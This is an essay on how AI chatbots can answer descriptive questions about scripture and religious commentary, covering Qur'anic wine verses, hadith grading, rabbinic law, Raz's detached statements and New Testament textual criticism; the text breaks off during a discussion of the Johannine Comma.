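# How an AI should answer questions about what scripture and classical commentary say

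## The questions people ask and the texts they ask about

Millions of people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about religious writings. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn the patterns of a very large body of text and produce new text from them. People ask what a verse says, whether a saying of Muhammad is authentic, how manuscripts differ, or how a medieval rabbi explained a difficult word. These questions are descriptive, which means they concern what a text, a scholar or a tradition says, and evidence about that source can answer them. A normative question concerns what is true, what is right or what the person asking ought to do. A chatbot can answer a descriptive question without taking a position on any normative one, but it has to get the sources right, and they are often more complicated than the question suggests.

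A sound answer to "What does the Qur'an say about wine?" depends on several separate facts, though the person asking may expect a single sentence. A chatbot can get any one of these facts wrong while getting the others right.

Some questions are about the wording of a text. Wine (*khamr* in Arabic) comes up in several places in the Qur'an. Verse 219 of chapter 2 says that wine and gambling carry great sin and some benefit, but that the sin outweighs the benefit. Verse 4:43 forbids believers to pray while drunk. Verse 5:90 classes wine with gambling and idolatrous practices as Satan's work and commands believers to shun it, while 47:15 promises rivers of wine in paradise. Quoting only one of these verses is misleading, even if the quotation is accurate. The wording of a single verse can also vary. Muslims recognise several recitations of the Qur'an, called *qira'at*, which differ in some vowels,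 consonants and words. At 2:219 most of them have "great sin" (*ithm kabir*), but the recitations of Hamza and al-Kisa'i, two early reciters from Kufa in Iraq, have "much sin" (*ithm kathir*). In Arabic script the two words differ only in the dots on one letter.

Some questions concern a text's source. Many people know the sentence "Every intoxicant is forbidden". It is a hadith, a report of what Muhammad said, did or approved, though some will assume that it comes from the Qur'an. A hadith consists of an *isnad*, the chain of named people who passed the report on, and a *matn*, its wording. Critics judge the authenticity of each hadith individually and give it a grade, such as sound, good, weak or forged. The hadith about intoxicants appears in the ninth-century collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, which Sunni Muslims rank above all others. Many other sayings in circulation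 have much weaker support.

Finally, some questions call for explanation. What the verses on *khamr* cover depends on how the word is defined, and Muslim jurists disagreed about that. Abu Hanifa, an eighth-century jurist whose followers formed one of the four Sunni schools of law, confined the word to a drink fermented from grape juice and applied milder rules to some other drinks. The other three schools extended it to everything that intoxicates. If an AI reports only the second view as "what the Qur'an says", it presents an interpretation, though a very widely held one, as the text itself.

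### How many people ask, and about what

The best available figures on such questions come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers estimated, from requests made between September 2025 and September 2026, that ChatGPT receives about 70 million a week on religion. About 22 million of these, a little under a third, concern the study of religious texts. Another 16 million concern religious practices and holidays, and a similar number concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

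About 45% of the religious requests concern Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Even 1% of the 70 million weekly requests is 700,000. Requests about Islam rise around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rise around Easter. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity concern Bible passages, and 13% concern worship, sermons or church practices. If the yearly shares hold in an ordinary week, people send 11 or 12 million messages about Bible passages.

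These figures show what people ask about, not what they believe. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* cautions that some users may be trying to learn about a faith other than their own. A Christian who asks what the Qur'an says about Jesus presumably counts towards Islam's 45%. The five named religions add up to 86%, which leaves roughly 10 million weekly requests for every other faith and for religion in general. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, objected that OpenAI had not explained how it recognises and counts requests about minority faiths, including modern Paganism. The objection matters most for small traditions, whose figures could change greatly if a classifier missed half the relevant messages. It has little effect on the main finding that people bring scripture to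 chatbots in very large numbers.

CEFE AI, a research initiative of several faith-based universities, found that religious queries made up roughly 5% of a public data set of millions of chatbot conversations, according to the Economist article *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*.

OpenAI's researchers, who also say that AI should not arbitrate religious truth, describe users who want help with difficult passages, relevant commentaries, or an account of how their own tradition approaches a question. All of this can be descriptive work. On its training site, OpenAI describes Palka, a pastor and chaplain to the Washington Nationals baseball team, whose congregants use ChatGPT to explore a hard passage before they speak with a pastor. One of them, who runs a lawn-care business, often brings Palka the chatbot's answer to discuss. Palka can catch mistakes in those answers,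 but many users will have no knowledgeable reader to check theirs.

### Layers of text

Most scriptures have a body of later writing around them, and much of what people believe is in a scripture is actually in that later writing. Four layers are worth distinguishing: the scripture itself, reports that people passed down alongside it, commentary, and works of law. This division fits Islam best and other traditions less neatly.

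In Islam the scripture is the Qur'an and the transmitted reports are the hadith. Shia Muslims have their own hadith collections, which also include reports from the Imams, whom they recognise as Muhammad's successors. Commentary on the Qur'an is called *tafsir*. Al-Tabari, who died in 923, wrote one of the most important works of tafsir, in which he often lists several earlier explanations of a verse, each with its own isnad (chain of transmitters), before giving his preference. An explanation taken from his work and labelled "al-Tabari's view" may well be one he rejected. Legal works form the last layer. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, stresses that Islamic jurisprudence separates the revealed sources from the methods for interpreting them, and both from the jurist's own reasoning. Jurists treat disagreement within reasonable bounds as a normal result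 of that reasoning, so "Islamic law says" is rarely a complete attribution.

Someone asking about Judaism might want to know whether the Torah forbids a cheeseburger. The Torah, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible, commands three times (Exodus 23:19 and 34:26, Deuteronomy 14:21) not to cook a kid in its mother's milk, but it doesn't mention eating meat with cheese. The broader rule comes from the rabbis. The Mishnah, a compilation of rabbinic law from about the year 200, forbids cooking meat in milk, with exceptions for fish and locusts. The Babylonian Talmud, the longer of two Talmuds and the one people usually mean by "the Talmud", combines the Mishnah with generations of later rabbinic discussion. In it, the school of Rabbi Ishmael explains that the command appears three times because one verse forbids cooking the mixture, one forbids eating it, and one forbids benefiting from it.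 Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator whose notes accompany the Torah in most traditional editions, repeats that explanation, and the *Shulchan Aruch*, a sixteenth-century law code, gives detailed instructions for following the rule.

So the text doesn't explicitly forbid cheeseburgers, but the law that the rabbis derived from it does. The Talmud belongs to more than one of the four layers, since it contains transmitted sayings, commentary and legal argument. It also preserves the losing side of many disputes. According to one passage, people in the town of Rabbi Yose the Galilean ate fowl with milk, which later Jewish law forbids. A chatbot could quote that passage word for word and still give a badly wrong impression of what the Talmud's readers took from it.

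Christianity has no close counterpart to the hadith with their chains of transmitters, but its scripture, later texts and doctrine can also differ. For example, Mark 6:3 names four brothers of Jesus (James, Joses, Judas and Simon) and mentions sisters. The *Protoevangelium of James*, a second-century work outside the Bible, describes Joseph as a widower with sons, and Epiphanius, a fourth-century bishop, took the brothers to be those sons. Jerome, who translated much of the Bible into Latin, argued in about 383 that they were cousins. He was answering Helvidius, who held that Mary and Joseph had further children, as many Protestants believe today. The modern Catholic catechism, an official summary of doctrine, treats the brothers as close relations and denies that Mary had other children. An AI can easily report Mark's wording, but the rest of the answer depends on whose reading the person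 wants, and a user who doesn't know that there are several readings can't ask for a particular one.

Hindu tradition classes the Vedas as *shruti* ("heard") and texts such as the epic *Mahabharata* as *smriti* ("remembered"). The *Mahabharata* contains the *Bhagavad Gita*, on which philosophers such as Shankara and Ramanuja wrote rival commentaries. Buddhists have no single canon. The Pali, Chinese and Tibetan collections only partly overlap, and Theravada Buddhists read the Pali texts with commentaries they associate mainly with Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century monk. Sikhs revere the *Guru Granth Sahib*, a collection of hymns by Sikh Gurus and other poets, and distinguish it from the *janamsakhis*, the traditional stories of Guru Nanak's life.

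### Where a chatbot's quotation comes from

A person who wants to quote a verse exactly will usually open a book, but a language model working from memory has no text to consult. During training, a program shows the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write, the model uses everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The program selects one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* the anthropologist Beth Singler describes this as remixing words according to which is likely to follow which. Her description dates from the first wave of religious chatbots and understates what current models can do, because developers now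 also train them to give correct answers. Neither kind of training puts a copy of the Qur'an inside the model.

This procedure can still yield perfect quotations. The opening of Genesis occurs so often in the training text, in the same few translations, that after "In the beginning God created" most of the probability falls on a single continuation. Errors are more likely when the text is rarer or its wording varies. The first line of Psalm 23 ends with "I shall not want" in the King James Version and "I lack nothing" in the New International Version, and a model may begin a psalm in one translation and drift into another. The result is a misquotation, a real passage in altered words. The model may have seen an obscure hadith or a line of medieval commentary only a few times, or never, and then the most likely next words are those that suit the genre. This can produce a fabrication, a passage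 or citation that does not exist in the named source.

The chance of an error also grows with the length of a quotation. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each word of a forty-word verse right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole verse right is then 0.99^40, or about 67%. Readers of scripture care about every word, so 99% accuracy per word is poor for a quotation, even though it would be excellent for a summary.

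In a retrieval system, the developer first stores a text, cut into passages with their references. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages that best match it, either by shared words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Ansari Chat, an open-source Islamic assistant in Ahmad's survey of the field, takes this approach with the Qur'an and hadith. Other products in the survey disclose little or nothing about where their answers come from, so their users cannot tell whether a passage comes from a stored text or from what the model learned in training.

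Retrieval removes the main cause of invented verses, but errors can still occur. The search may return the wrong passage, or the model may change a word while copying the right one. It is safer for the software to print the stored passage directly and for the model to write only the surrounding explanation. Even then, the stored text might be an unreliable edition or a collection of hadith without their grades. When the store holds nothing relevant, the system should decline to give a quotation. If the model quotes from memory instead, it may again invent a verse, and the user may see no difference.

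Fabrications do more harm because they are hard for readers to spot. Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of theology and computer science, warned in Scientific American that people could be "severely misled" if they believed a chatbot's inventions were really in the Qur'an or the New Testament. Readers are likely to believe them because scripture has a strong and familiar style, and style is what a language model imitates best. Most readers also know their scripture in translation, often in more than one, so a sentence they do not recognise looks like it comes from a translation they have not read. People made this sort of mistake long before computers. Many think "God helps those who help themselves" is in the Bible, but it is not. A chatbot can add a chapter and verse number to such a sentence, which makes it look as if somebody had checked it.

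Ahmad points out that an invented response, a weak hadith and a contested but well-established legal opinion may all appear equally authoritative to the user. Traditional scholars had ways of marking the difference, such as grading the hadith or noting that others disagreed, but a chatbot's answer can omit these marks and still read fluently. How easily a reader can check the answer depends on the kind of text it cites. Anyone with a phone can look up a Qur'anic verse by number in less than a minute, but few users could check a sentence credited to an untranslated thirty-volume Arabic commentary, even if they thought to try.

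## Reporting what a text says and judging what is right

Looking up a citation can show whether a sentence is in a book, but not whether it is true or whether anyone ought to obey it. For example, a rabbi, a Baptist and an atheist can all confirm that Exodus 20 tells the Israelites to keep the seventh day holy, and still disagree about whether and how people should keep it today.

Normative questions about what is true concern the religion's own claims, such as the claim that God spoke to Moses at Sinai. Descriptive questions, about what a source says, also have true and false answers. They include historical questions about who wrote the source, when, and whether the person whose name it carries had anything to do with it.

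One way to tell descriptive questions from normative ones is to ask whether a believer and an unbeliever with the same books and training could agree on the answer without either changing their mind about the religion. If they could, the question is descriptive. This test usually works, but it works less well for the date of the book of Daniel. The book presents the visions of a Jewish exile in Babylon in the sixth century BC, but most historians date its final form to about 165 BC, because chapter 11 closely follows the wars of the Greek kings of Egypt and Syria up to roughly that point. A reader who believes that God reveals the future can reply that a prophet should be expected to predict accurately. Historians also argue that the chapter is inaccurate after that point, because it places the death of the last king near Jerusalem, while Antiochus IV, the king they take it to mean, died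 in Persia. Some conservative interpreters reply that the closing verses concern a later figure. Part of this dispute is therefore about ordinary evidence and part is about whether prophecy happens, and an answer that gives the reasons along with the date lets the reader see which part is which.

### Speaking from a point of view one does not share

Many questions about religion look normative only because they contain the word "should". *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes and analyses an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An Orthodox Jew who knows little of Jewish law asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in it, "What should I do?" The friend replies that he should do such and such. Both know that the question was about what Judaism requires, and that the friend is not giving his own view of what the man ought to do.

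Raz called the friend's reply a detached statement, meaning a statement of what follows from a body of norms, made without endorsing them. The same words from a rabbi would normally be a committed statement, because the rabbi accepts the law and means that the man really ought to follow it. In Raz's other example, a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." The meat-eater can give this useful warning without thinking that eating meat is wrong.

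The sentence "According to the Hanafi school, crab is forbidden" is true because Hanafi jurists, who follow Abu Hanifa, allow fish but forbid other sea animals. Whether the sentence is true depends on the school's law, not on what the speaker believes. An atheist can say it truthfully, and so can a Hanafi or a follower of the Maliki school, which allows crab. A devout Hanafi who said that the school permits crab would be wrong. "Crab is forbidden", said by somebody who means it, is a different claim. It is true only if people really ought not to eat crab, and reading Hanafi law books cannot establish that for someone who does not accept their authority.

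The same holds for norms that almost everyone rejects. Deuteronomy 21 says that the men of the town shall stone a stubborn and rebellious son. Anyone can report this accurately without recommending it.

Philosophers of law disagree about what sort of statement Raz found. H. L. A. Hart distinguished internal statements, which people make when they accept a rule and use it to guide or criticise conduct, from external statements, which observers make to describe the rule or the people who follow it. Carpentier explains in *Legal Statements* that Raz thought detached statements fit neither description. The Catholic friend gives advice that the man can act on, so he does more than report how Jews behave or what they accept, but he advises from a point of view that he doesn't hold. Critics find this mixture of describing and advising hard to make sense of.

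McBride's way out is to treat the friend's advice as a conditional, and it matters where the "ought" goes. Let I stand for "you intend to act as Orthodox Judaism requires", A for the act in question, and O for "you ought". The obvious reading is

I → O(A)

or "if you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you ought to do A". McBride rejects it. Given I, it follows that you ought to do A, full stop, so a person could create a real duty to do almost anything simply by intending to follow a code that demands it. McBride puts the "ought" around the whole conditional instead:

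O(I → A)

The man can now comply either by doing A or by ceasing to intend to live as an Orthodox Jew, so it no longer follows from I and O(I → A) that he ought to do A. McBride accepts an odd consequence of the proposal, that you ought, if you intend to be a serial killer, to murder several people. This is harmless because the norm against murder overrides it, so the would-be killer ought to drop the intention.

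On this account, the truth of the friend's advice still depends partly on what rabbinical law requires, which is a matter of fact. McBride adds that finding this out may take difficult interpretation, and sometimes moral judgment. Jewish law has such cases. The Talmud gives a neighbour the first chance to buy adjoining land, based on the verse "do what is right and good" (Deuteronomy 6:18), and a judge who extends that rule to a new situation has to decide what is fair.

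An AI system can answer questions about religious law before philosophers settle this dispute. Carpentier points out that if calling a norm valid means only that it belongs to a certain system, there is no need for a special category of detached statements. A speaker who adds "according to the Hanafi school" is stating exactly that the norm belongs to that system. This is an ordinary report, and every theory in the dispute counts it as true if the school does teach the norm.

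The unlabelled version, "You should not eat it", is riskier. It works in Raz's example because the two friends know each other and both know whose law is in question. A stranger who asks a chatbot "Can I eat crab?" may get the Hanafi answer because of something earlier in the conversation, and mistake it for the view of all Muslims or the chatbot's own opinion. Adding "according to the Hanafi school" prevents both mistakes, and the label remains if the person forwards the answer.

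### Suspending judgment and asking believers

University departments of religion have long faced the same problem, since their scholars may not hold the faiths they describe. Cox (2003), in *Religion without God*, traces the usual solution to the sociologist Peter Berger and the Scottish scholar of religion Ninian Smart. Both wanted scholars to set aside the question of whether a religion's claims are true while they study it. The older term for this is *epoché*, from the Greek for holding back. Berger called it "methodological atheism". Smart objected that this phrase implies that the objects of faith are not real, and preferred "methodological agnosticism". On Smart's approach, a scholar writes that Muslims believe the angel Gabriel brought the Qur'an to Muhammad, without saying that Gabriel did so or that Muhammad imagined it.

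Cox gives Walter van Beek and Thomas Blakely as a good example of this way of suspending judgment. They define religion as human interaction with a reality that a culture postulates and that nobody can falsify. Their definition suggests that scholars should suspend judgment only about claims nobody can check. That includes whether Gabriel spoke to Muhammad, but not whether a verse appears in an early manuscript or whether a ninth-century critic rejected a particular hadith. If every critic who examined a saying called it a forgery, replying "Some Muslims believe that Muhammad said this" to someone who asked whether it is authentic avoids the question.

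Cox also reports two objections to Smart. Michael Bourdillon, an anthropologist, argued that scholars cannot keep their own judgments out of their work and would do better to state them openly. Timothy Fitzgerald argued that an approach defined by agnosticism about the sacred has already made the sacred the centre of the subject, and so has a theological starting point. Fitzgerald's objection is mostly about what religion departments are for and has little bearing on whether a verse contains a given word. Bourdillon's is more serious here, because someone who refuses to say whether Islam is true still has to choose which verse to quote first and which jurist to leave out, and those choices can favour one side even if every statement is true. Cox concludes that agnosticism about God is beside the point because the study of religions is not the study of God, which seems right for most questions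 about texts.

Smart's rule governs what an outsider may claim. Wilfred Cantwell Smith, a Canadian scholar of Islam, was more concerned with whether believers would recognise the result. In *Comparative Religion*, a 1959 essay, he proposed that a statement about a religion is valid only if that religion's believers can acknowledge it. An outsider's account of what Islam means to those who live by it is therefore valid only if Muslims "can say 'amen' to it". By "religion" Smith meant the faith in people's hearts, so an account that believers do not recognise describes something other than their faith.

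People often quote the rule without the limits that Smith put on it. It does not cover what he called the external data of religion, about which an outsider can discover things that insiders do not know and may not want to accept. Insiders speak with authority only about their religion as it is now, because religions change and most believers do not notice. Believers' approval also doesn't prove a statement correct, since they may approve of it because it flatters them. Outsiders can explain a religion too. Smith thought that part of a book by Kenneth Cragg, a Christian, explained Islam to Christians better than any modern Muslim had. The aim was an account that makes sense in at least two traditions at once, the scholar's own and that of the people described.

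The rule is harder to apply when believers disagree. Qur'an 33:40 calls Muhammad "the seal of the prophets", which nearly all Muslims take to mean that no prophet comes after him. The main branch of the Ahmadiyya movement, which began in British India in 1889, reads the verse differently and regards its founder, Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, as a prophet under Muhammad's law. Most Muslims would accept the statement "Muslims believe that there is no prophet after Muhammad", but Ahmadis would not. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, though many other Muslims disagree, and Pakistan's constitution has classified them as non-Muslim since 1974. To test whether the statement is valid, somebody must first decide whose agreement counts, which is already in dispute. Stevens (1985), in *Wilfred Cantwell Smith's Concept of Faith*, made the related criticism that Smith's idea of faith deals poorly with conflicting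 claims to truth and undervalues the institutional side of religion.

The rule still helps somewhat if the statement names the parties. People on both sides could accept this sentence as a report, though each side thinks the other is mistaken: "Most Muslims read the verse as ruling out any later prophet, and Ahmadis, who regard themselves as Muslims, read it as allowing one who follows Muhammad's law." It also reports the dispute over whether Ahmadis are Muslims without settling it.

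Believers and historians can also disagree about who wrote a text and when. The Zohar, the central work of Jewish mysticism, is largely an Aramaic commentary on the Torah. It appeared in Spain in the late thirteenth century, but tradition credits it to Shimon bar Yochai, a second-century rabbi. In 1941 Gershom Scholem, who founded the modern academic study of Jewish mysticism, argued that the Spanish kabbalist Moses de León had written most of it, citing its language and its borrowings from books written after Shimon's time. Later historians tend to credit a group of authors, but they agree with Scholem about the period. Many Orthodox Jews do not accept that dating.

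The date of a book is a historical matter, so it seems to fall under Smith's exemption for external data, over which believers have no veto. But for many who revere the Zohar, its origin is also part of what they believe about it and part of why they revere it. Believers can confirm that their tradition ascribes the Zohar to Shimon bar Yochai, while the claim that medieval Spanish authors wrote it depends on the historical evidence. An answer can include both, as long as it doesn't present the historians' date as something Hasidic Jews hold or the traditional authorship as an open question among historians. Believers also disagree about the Zohar's origin. Jacob Emden, a devout eighteenth-century rabbi, argued that parts of it were late.

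### Teaching about religion in American public schools

The law has required American public schools to distinguish between describing a religion and promoting it. In *Abington v. Schempp* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Pennsylvania law and a Baltimore rule under which schools opened the day with Bible reading and the Lord's Prayer. The Court held that these were religious exercises, which states could not require because the First Amendment bars the government from establishing a religion. The opinion still allowed study of the Bible or religion when "presented objectively as part of a secular program of education".

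The Baltimore readings were accurate and "without comment", and nobody told the children what to believe, but they were still worship because of the purpose the school used them for. An accurate recitation is therefore not necessarily descriptive. The choice of translation also mattered. Madalyn Murray and her son, who brought the Baltimore case, alleged that the schools uniformly read from the King James Version, a Protestant translation. The rule allowed pupils to use the Catholic Douay version instead, and the Court took this as evidence that the state itself recognised the exercise as religious.

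Educators turned the decision into rules for teaching. According to the Freedom Forum's *Teaching About Religion*, a coalition of 17 religious and educational organisations agreed in 1988 that a school's approach should be academic, not devotional, and should aim for awareness of religions without pressing pupils to accept any of them. In 2010 the American Academy of Religion, the main association of scholars in the field, approved guidelines for schools based on the same distinction between devotional and non-devotional teaching. Under its later guidelines for colleges, the *AAR Religious Literacy Guidelines*, every graduate should be able to tell "confessional or prescriptive statements" about religion from descriptive or analytical ones. The guidelines include a comparison of the name "religious studies" with "Russian studies", which does not imply that those who do it are Russian.

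The Academy adds that religions are internally diverse and change over time. A teacher can overlook this even while keeping a neutral tone. Saying "Christians believe that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ" doesn't promote any religion, but it describes Catholics and leaves out Baptists. According to an article in Education Week (2018), keeping conviction apart from study respects each person's faith without presuming that one stance represents a whole tradition.

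A chatbot is in a different position from a public school because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, and most chatbot users are not pupils required by law to attend. If a child asked a public school teacher "What should I do, as a Jew?", the teacher would probably tell the child to ask a parent or rabbi. Raz's Catholic expert answers the question, and can do so without preaching.

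### Sorting the borderline questions

The wording of a question rarely makes clear whether the person is asking what a text says or what is right, and it can suggest one when they mean the other. The eight questions below are common ones, or close to them.

| Question | Kind | What makes it so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this food allowed in the Hanafi school? | Descriptive | It names the body of law. The answer may be "the jurists disagree": crab is out, but Hanafis dispute whether shrimp counts as fish. |
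| Did the Buddha forbid eating meat? | Descriptive | It asks what Buddhist texts report. In the Pali texts he lets monks eat meat unless they see, hear or suspect that someone killed the animal for them. The *Lankavatara Sutra*, a Mahayana text, has him condemn eating it. |
| Is this hadith authentic? | Descriptive, in more than one sense | It may ask for a critic's grade or for a historian's opinion. It turns normative if the person means "Must I act on it?" |
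| Do I have to keep my hair uncut as a Sikh? | Mixed | "As a Sikh" asks what the tradition requires, and the code of conduct that Sikh authorities approved in 1945 requires uncut hair. "Do I have to" may also ask whether to obey. |
| Does the Bible condone slavery? | Mixed | What the laws permit is descriptive. "Condone" adds a moral judgment. |
| Does Isaiah 7:14 predict the birth of Jesus? | Mixed | The meaning of the Hebrew word *almah* (young woman), and Matthew's use of the verse, are matters of evidence. Whether God foretold the birth is a matter of faith. |
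| Is caste really part of Hinduism? | Mixed | Texts such as the *Laws of Manu* assign duties by class. "Really" asks which texts and customs ought to count. |
| Is it wrong to lend money at interest? | Normative | It names no source. With "according to the Qur'an" added, it becomes descriptive. |

The hadith question in the table has two kinds of answer. "Authentic" is the usual English for *sahih*, the highest grade a Muslim critic can give, so one correct answer reports the grades, for example that one critic judged the hadith sound and another judged it weak. A historian who works outside that system may ask whether Muhammad spoke the words, and may reach a different answer by different methods. Both answers are descriptive, and both can be right about what they report, but a bare "yes" does not tell the user which one the AI is giving.

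Answering yes or no to "Does the Bible condone slavery?" makes a moral judgment as well as a claim about the text, because to condone something is to accept or overlook it although it is wrong. If "condone" is replaced with "permit", "regulate" or "forbid", much of the question has a definite answer. Leviticus 25 lets Israelites buy slaves from the surrounding nations and leave them to their children. Exodus 21:16 sets the death penalty for kidnapping a person to sell, and Deuteronomy 23 forbids handing an escaped slave back to the owner. Ephesians 6 tells slaves to obey their masters. No passage abolishes slavery. Readers have disagreed for centuries about whether the Bible as a whole supports abolition, and American slaveholders and abolitionists both quoted it. An AI can report this disagreement and say who took each side. Slavery was wrong regardless of how many verses permit or restrict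 it.

The question about caste shows how a word like "really" can make the answer a judgment rather than a description. In 1936 B. R. Ambedkar, the jurist who later led the drafting of India's constitution, argued that caste rests on the authority of the Hindu scriptures. Mohandas Gandhi replied that caste had nothing to do with religion. They could have agreed on what every line of the *Laws of Manu* says and still disagreed about whether Hinduism supports caste, because Gandhi thought that nothing contrary to reason and morality could count as scripture. A chatbot that answers "no, caste is a social custom" has taken Gandhi's side, probably without the user noticing.

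### The objection that every description is an interpretation

All of this assumes that somebody can report what a text says. A well-known line of argument in philosophy and literary theory casts doubt on that. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. To report what a passage says, a reader has to decide what its words mean, what kind of writing it is and which other passages bear on it.
2. Readers learn how to make these decisions from a tradition or a community.
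3. No reader can put all of that learning aside and compare a reading with the bare text.
4. So every report of what a text says is an interpretation.
5. So no report has a better claim than any other to be what the text says, and a "descriptive" answer only passes on the outlook of whoever gives it.

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer gave the classic defence of the second and third steps in *Truth and Method* (1960). He argued that readers always come to a text with "prejudices", meaning inherited judgments, and could not understand it without them. The American literary theorist Stanley Fish went further in *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, arguing that agreement among readers shows the power of an "interpretive community" to produce the object its members agree about, rather than the existence of a stable object in front of them. The fifth step would be the damaging one,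 and Fish came close to it in *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976), where he wrote that his view relieved him of "the obligation to be right" and demanded only that he be interesting.

The first four steps are largely correct, and scripture illustrates them well. The earliest manuscripts of the Qur'an have no vowel signs and few of the dots that distinguish similar letters, so a reader needs a tradition of recitation to read them aloud. The fifth step does not follow from the others. Readings can differ in quality even though all of them are interpretations, just as maps can differ in accuracy even though all of them are drawings.

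In the verses on wine, Abu Hanifa defined *khamr* narrowly and the other Sunni schools defined it broadly, and both sides could cite Arabic usage and hadith. A third reader who proposed that 5:90 allows wine in moderation would have to explain why the verse calls wine Satan's work and tells believers to shun it, and would find no help in the wording or the surrounding verses. All three readings are interpretations, but the source supports the first two much better than the third.

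Fish answers that the standards for judging whether a text supports a reading also belong to a community. One community counts hadith as evidence for the meaning of a verse, and another does not. This is true, and it is why an honest AI says whose standards it is applying. But communities that disagree about a great deal still share many of these standards. The jurists who disagreed over *khamr* all accepted the wording of the verse, and a devout reader and a hostile one will both reject a quotation that is not in the book.

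Fish's own best example also seems to count against the fifth step. He considers the suggestion that William Faulkner's story "A Rose for Emily" is about Eskimos. Critics would reject that reading today, he says, but they might take it up if someone found a letter in which Faulkner confided that he believed himself to be an Eskimo changeling. Fish means this to show that what critics will accept depends on their current assumptions and not on the text alone. But the critics in his example would change their minds because of the letter, which is evidence about the source.

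Fish also complains that people who believe in fixed meanings can explain disagreement only as a kind of error, since on their view the truth is plain to see. That is a fair complaint against anyone who insists that each verse has one obvious meaning. But an AI can describe what a text says without insisting on this. It can report that the evidence supports two readings of *khamr* and is not enough to choose between them.

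Gadamer did not accept the fifth step. He held that careful readers use the text to correct the expectations they brought to it, which would be impossible if those expectations settled everything beforehand.

Statements about a text also differ in how much interpretation they need. "Qur'an 5:90 contains the word *khamr*" needs so little that an AI can say it without attributing it to anyone. "The Qur'an forbids beer" depends on what *khamr* covers, so an AI should name the schools that interpret the word that way. Abu Hanifa would not have made that statement, because he did not count drinks made from grain as *khamr*.

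## Which wording counts as the text

Saying that Qur'an 5:90 contains the word *khamr* assumes that every copy has that word there, and every copy does. In many other places copies of scripture differ, and so do recitations and translations, so "What does the verse say?" may have more than one correct answer. In the King James Version, 1 John 5:7 says that the Father, the Word and the Holy Ghost are one. The New International Version has only "For there are three that testify" at that verse, because its translators worked from a different Greek text.

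A variant reading is a difference in wording between manuscripts, or between recognised recitations, of the same passage. Christians, Jews and Muslims have handled variant readings differently, and an AI needs to know which approach applies to the verse it is asked about.

### How editors choose between Greek manuscripts

No original manuscript of any New Testament book survives. The Institute for New Testament Textual Research (INTF) in Münster, Germany, is a leading centre for the study of the surviving copies. INTF's *The Coherence-Based Genealogical Method* puts their number at about 5,700, most of them from after the year 1000. The oldest fragments date from the second century, and the oldest complete or nearly complete copies, Codex Vaticanus and Codex Sinaiticus, date from the fourth. No two copies agree exactly. In most places where the wording varies, only one or a few manuscripts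 differ from the rest, but in about a tenth of these places the manuscripts are seriously divided.

Editors compare the surviving manuscripts to make a critical edition, a reconstructed text with the rejected readings listed in notes. They also use ancient translations and quotations by early Christian writers, and they call all these sources "witnesses". Editors give a reading more weight if its witnesses are old and come from places far apart, because a change that a scribe made in one town took time to reach copies in Egypt, Syria and Gaul. The number of copies matters much less, because four hundred medieval manuscripts that descend from one lost copy are evidence only of what that copy contained.

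Editors also consider how scribes tended to change the text. A scribe could skip from one phrase to the same phrase further down and leave out the words in between. Scribes also changed one Gospel to match another. Luke's version of the Lord's Prayer begins simply "Father" in the oldest copies, while most later ones have Matthew's "Our Father in heaven". A scribe who knew Matthew's version by heart might easily lengthen Luke's, but it is hard to see why anyone would shorten it. Editors generally prefer the reading that best explains how the others arose.

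These considerations do not always settle the matter. In Revelation 20:5, most Bibles say that the rest of the dead did not come to life until the thousand years were over. Codex Sinaiticus and many later copies lack this sentence. The sentence before it also ends with "a thousand years", so a scribe could have skipped it by accident. Yet the sixth edition of the United Bible Societies' Greek New Testament, which translators use worldwide, rejects the sentence. Gurry, in *The Greek New Testament, 6th Revised Edition*, thinks this decision is wrong and suggests the change could affect what Christians believe about the thousand-year reign of Christ. The new edition makes 165 changes to the text of Mark, Acts and Revelation, so a claim about what the Greek says can depend on the year of the edition used.

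The editors who made those changes used the Coherence-Based Genealogical Method, which Gerd Mink developed at INTF. It deals with a problem that defeats an ordinary family tree. A scribe could copy one manuscript while correcting it against another, so a copy may have several parents. The method works roughly like this:

1. A computer compares every pair of manuscripts wherever the wording varies, and calculates how often they agree.
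2. At each of these places the editors decide, where they can, which reading gave rise to which.
3. The computer counts how often each manuscript in a pair has the earlier reading. Suppose two manuscripts differ in 300 places, and the editors judge that the first has the earlier reading in 180 and the second in 70, with 50 undecided. The first manuscript's text is then a possible ancestor of the second's, even if the first is the younger object.
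4. The editors return to the difficult places. If the manuscripts that share a reading are close relatives, it probably arose once and spread. If they are otherwise far apart, several scribes probably made the same change independently.

Step 3 depends on the judgments in step 2, so the method can show editors where their decisions fit badly together, but it cannot make the decisions for them. It also reaches back only to what INTF calls the initial text, from which the surviving copies descend. This text may differ from what the author wrote.

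The United Bible Societies' committee grades its certainty about disputed readings from A to D. Gurry counts 269 As, 447 Bs, 235 Cs and only 17 Ds, and notes that the committee has misgivings about the system. Still, a reader learns more from a grade than from "scholars disagree".

### The three heavenly witnesses in 1 John

The evidence at 1 John 5:7–8 is unusually one-sided. In the shorter text, the Spirit, the water and the blood bear witness, and these three agree. The longer text first lists three witnesses in heaven, "the Father, the Word, and the Holy Ghost ...". Scholars call the additional words the Johannine Comma, "comma" being an old term for a short clause.

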